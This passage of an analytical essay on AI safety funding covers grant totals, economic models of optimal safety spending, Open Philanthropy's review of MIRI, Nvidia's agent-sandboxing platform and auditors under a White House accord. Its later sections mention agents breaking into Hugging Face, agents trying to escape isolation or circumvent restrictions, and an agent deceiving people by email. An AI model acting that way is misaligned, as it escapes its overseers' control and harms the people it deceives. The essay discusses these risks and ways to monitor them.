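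Motive matters when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's unreleased models or most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its acceleration. A claim based on that evidence deserves less weight if it comes only from someone who profits when people believe it, and more if an independent evaluator has seen the data. Embedded evaluators would help, whatever Amodei's reasons for proposing them, if they can publish what they find.

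Ignoring everyone with a financial stake would not settle the dispute. It would remove Amodei, Altman and Musk from one side, and Huang, Andreessen and LeCun from the other. Among those left, Bengio disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

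## How spending on AI safety is argued for and decided

People who disagree about the size of a risk still have to decide how much to spend to reduce it. "AI safety funding" can mean the cost of AI companies' own safety teams, grants from philanthropists, the budgets of government institutes, or investment in companies that sell safety products. The most detailed figures are for grants.

### Who pays for safety work now

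Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders and estimates how much each gives to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
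| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Both totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money appears twice. The 2026 column also includes money that funders may not have given yet. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

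More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion for 2026. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it combines two of Coefficient's funds. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

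AI companies may spend as much on safety as the philanthropists, but it is hard to tell. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing in the second quarter, at least 73% of it on uses other than serving paying customers. If that 73% was all research and the week was typical, safety computing cost about $240 million in three months, compared with Coefficient's $351 million in all of 2025. The real figure could be much lower, since the 73% includes free users and internal use, and staff had to label the work as best they could.

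The prospectus doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic says there that it plans computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan had to take the 6% from a different document. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but that duty doesn't specify an amount. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Such a pledge becomes a smaller share of the company's total computing power as it buys more chips.

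Some government and company money is pooled. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer gave. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research organisation FAR.AI received over $30 million in commitments in 2025, partly from Coefficient and partly from a fund supported by an industry body. Anyone who adds recipients' figures to funders' figures will count such money twice.

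Coefficient also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the AI policies it pays people to work on. According to Manifund, Coefficient plans to put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027.

### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from a figure that US agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, about $10 million per statistical life. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, one of them will die on average, so removing the risk is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's US economic output per person (about $85,000).

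If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next 10 to 20 years, and money could remove that risk completely, it could make sense for people to pay 5–10% of their income every year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

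Money probably can't remove the whole risk, so Jones needs a formula for how much it does remove:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

- δ(x) is the risk of extinction that remains after people spend x.
- δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, 1% in the baseline.
- φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, 50% in the baseline.
- α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, a whole year's GDP removes half of it.

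He then looks for the spending at which one more dollar of safety is worth exactly one dollar of consumption.

| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
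| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the model, that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equation seems to measure the value of a life in years of income but include only one year of the ten-year programme's cost. If the full cost is counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

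The $100,000 comparison still holds despite this, and it gives a simpler test. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Jones's baseline assumptions give a reduction of about 0.033 points, which is too small, but the spending would be worthwhile if safety work were three times as effective as he guesses.

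### The inputs nobody has measured

Regulators use a figure for the value of a life every day. Critics call the size of the risk and the effect of spending on it speculative, and Jones did not measure either. He calls a 1% risk "a reasonable benchmark" and mentions the surveys of AI researchers. His simulations only show what follows from the ranges he chose. Many sceptics would use a risk below 0.1% in every run, but he made every risk between 0% and 2% equally likely, so only one run in 20 used a risk that low.

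*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a related model by two other economists, has the same gap. It finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even on Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk, and concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But the calculation compares a world with the risk to a world without it, and complete safety isn't available to buy. The amount people would pay to eliminate the risk doesn't show that another billion dollars of research would reduce it.

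*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without analyzing its incentives to harm or help them. That is a fair description. The models take the harm as an input, so they can't be used to persuade anyone who doubts it.

The inputs matter much less at today's level of spending. The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 comes to about $5.50 per American. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it lowers each American's risk of death by about one in 1.8 million, even if nobody else in the world benefits. This argument doesn't depend on Carlsmith's premises or anyone's P(doom). It does assume, as Jones's formula does, that safety work reduces the risk on balance, which is not certain because some safety research also makes AI more capable.

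One percent of US GDP would be about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what the philanthropists expect to give. The field probably could not use that much. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own grants. The first billion dollars may therefore do far more good than the hundredth billion.

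### Taking the computing power from someone else

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks a narrower question than Jones. If an AI company had to give more computing power to safety research, should it take that power from customers or from the research that makes its models more capable? The first choice would give customers less service now, and the second would make them wait longer for better models.

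In Gan's model, where the computing power for safety should come from depends mainly on how much customers could use once the company no longer needs it for capability research. With his baseline numbers, it should come only from customers' share if they could then use more than 63.5% of the total, and from capability research as well if they could use less. This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, 25% or 5%, so two regulators who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

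They would still disagree about how much the safety spending would reduce the risk. In the model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to about 15%, by taking it from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Gan derived the effect of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a stricter regime would lower the chance from 75% to 40%, and he treats that drop as the result of a 12-month pause. He says these numbers show what that judgement implies and are not estimates. A company could, however, record the shares of computing power, and an outsider could check them.

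### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy tried to assess theoretical safety research directly. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results on "agent foundations", its mathematical work on how a highly reliable AI should reason. Four were about how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

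Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review the work, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand why it might matter. The advisers included Amodei and Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky about method in 2013. Most reviewers found the results technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy concluded that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced about as much in one to three years.

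The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so that scenario looks like the relevant one.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have enough time to discuss the work with its researchers. Reviewers of unusual research may well have this problem, but the prediction also meant that bad reviews would be little evidence against MIRI's work. In a public reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) nevertheless called the reviews "very valuable".

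Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant despite its "strong reservations" because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted people with different approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the alignment problem early.

Then a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation wrote a very positive review of one of the five results, logical induction. Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected, with $3.75 million over three years. It was still sceptical on balance, but it now thought that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One more review had helped raise the yearly grant to two and a half times its previous size, which shows how little evidence the funder had. Open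 Philanthropy also said it was less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI because it had since made other grants in the field.

The review is good evidence that capable people found this research unimpressive and of doubtful use. It can't show whether the research made anyone safer, and it assessed proposed solutions rather than theoretical risk models. The same funder seems to have been more receptive to the risk models. Open Philanthropy says its early conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to make AI risk one of its focus areas, so MIRI's warnings may have influenced far more funding than its theorems attracted.

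### Whether talk of doom scares money away

Huang thinks warnings have the opposite effect. On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, he complained that 90% of the messaging was about the end of the world. TechSpot quotes him as saying this was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". He said these investments would also make AI more functional, productive and useful, so he was talking about investment in AI generally, with safety as one of the benefits.

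He gave no evidence in the passage. Evidence would need to show that investment in AI, or in making it safer, fell or grew more slowly after prominent warnings than it otherwise would have, and that investors who turned down a company gave the warnings as a reason. A researcher could also show investors the same business plan with and without a news story about extinction, and compare how much they would invest.

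The funding trends do not support him. Philanthropic funding for safety is on course to roughly triple in 2026, a year of prominent warnings. Anthropic's spending on computing quadrupled in the year to June, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy more at roughly $800 billion. CBS News reported that the company's share offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, even though its prospectus mentions existential risk.

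Trends can't refute Huang either, because nobody knows how much people would have invested without the warnings. Fast progress in AI could have increased both the fear and the investment. His claim might be true of ordinary engineering inside companies, such as work to make a chatbot's answers more accurate, where outsiders can't see the budgets. But Huang is making a claim about cause and effect, so he has to provide evidence for it, as he asks people who predict catastrophe to do.

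There is better evidence that risk narratives created the field's funding. When GiveWell looked into the subject, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* lists only a few others. The Future of Life Institute awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, and its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) calls the programme the first global research effort on keeping AI safe. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the programme could fund all the strongest proposals, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant*. No AI system of that time could have threatened humanity, so these donors must have been responding to arguments about future systems.

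The reasons have changed since then. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because powerful AI may arrive sooner than many experts expected. The head of its AI grants mentions rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and personal daily use of AI. These are observations rather than theorems, but they are a reason to fund safety only for someone who already believes that powerful AI would be dangerous, and that belief came from the older arguments. The funder also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready for it, a reason unrelated to the size of the risk.

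Few people are involved. If Tuna and Moskovitz had not been persuaded, more than half of the money in Manifund's table would be missing, so the growth in funding is weak evidence of how convincing the arguments are to people in general.

### Safety as a product

On 28 September 2026, Huang's own company, Nvidia, began to offer its Open Agent Safety Platform for AI agents. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes the platform's two main parts. OpenShell runs an agent in an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, tools, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from outside, on separate Nvidia processors. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave the environment.

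Engineers can build this platform without a theory of superintelligence. Restricting what a program can reach is an old practice in computer security, and Nvidia advertised the platform by citing a real incident. One of its vice presidents said that, from what the company knew, the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. He was selling the product, and the platform wasn't in use during the break-in, so the incident doesn't show whether he was right. Nvidia could test the claim by running similar agents with and without the platform, then publishing how many got out and how often Sentry stopped an agent doing nothing wrong.

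Theory is still useful for deciding what to guard against. Omohundro's argument suggests that an agent with a harmless task might try to get around its restrictions, so a buyer has reason to use the platform even for agents whose instructions don't look suspicious. Isolation also has a limit that monitoring at the boundary doesn't remove, because an agent with permission to send emails can deceive the people who read them without leaving its environment.

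Hong points out that Nvidia profits from the platform because more security means more demand for its chips. This makes the product a small counterexample to Huang's claim in January, since fear of rogue agents gave customers a reason to invest in safer AI. But while a company will pay to avoid a break-in that could lead to a lawsuit, it has much less reason to pay to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others. That is why Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

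### The auditors due by the end of December

Public commitments can lead companies to spend money on safety measures that customers would not ask for. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. According to Gan, internal teams make sure that the controls work, independent auditors assess them, and a committee of the board oversees the results. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check.

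The accord doesn't depend on a theoretical risk model. President Trump signed it two weeks after he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and companies in many industries have internal controls and outside auditors for much more ordinary reasons. The accord also sets no level of spending. A company could keep the promise with a team of five or five hundred, and Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to devote any computing power to safety research.

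Auditing a company's safety work raises the theoretical questions again. Auditors can easily check whether a safety team exists and whether it reports to the board. To check whether the company monitors alignment properly, they need to know what counts as misalignment and how to measure it, and there is no agreed measure of severe misalignment. If the standards leave this open, an auditor may confirm only that the company ran the tests it chose for itself.

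Auditors could also collect the figures that Jones lacked. They could ask each company to label its safety spending in the same way all year, instead of for one week, and to record how often its agents get past their restrictions. After a few years, auditors might be able to see whether the companies that spent more had fewer failures. This would be the first measurement of what safety spending achieves, though it would not show how spending affects the risk of extinction.
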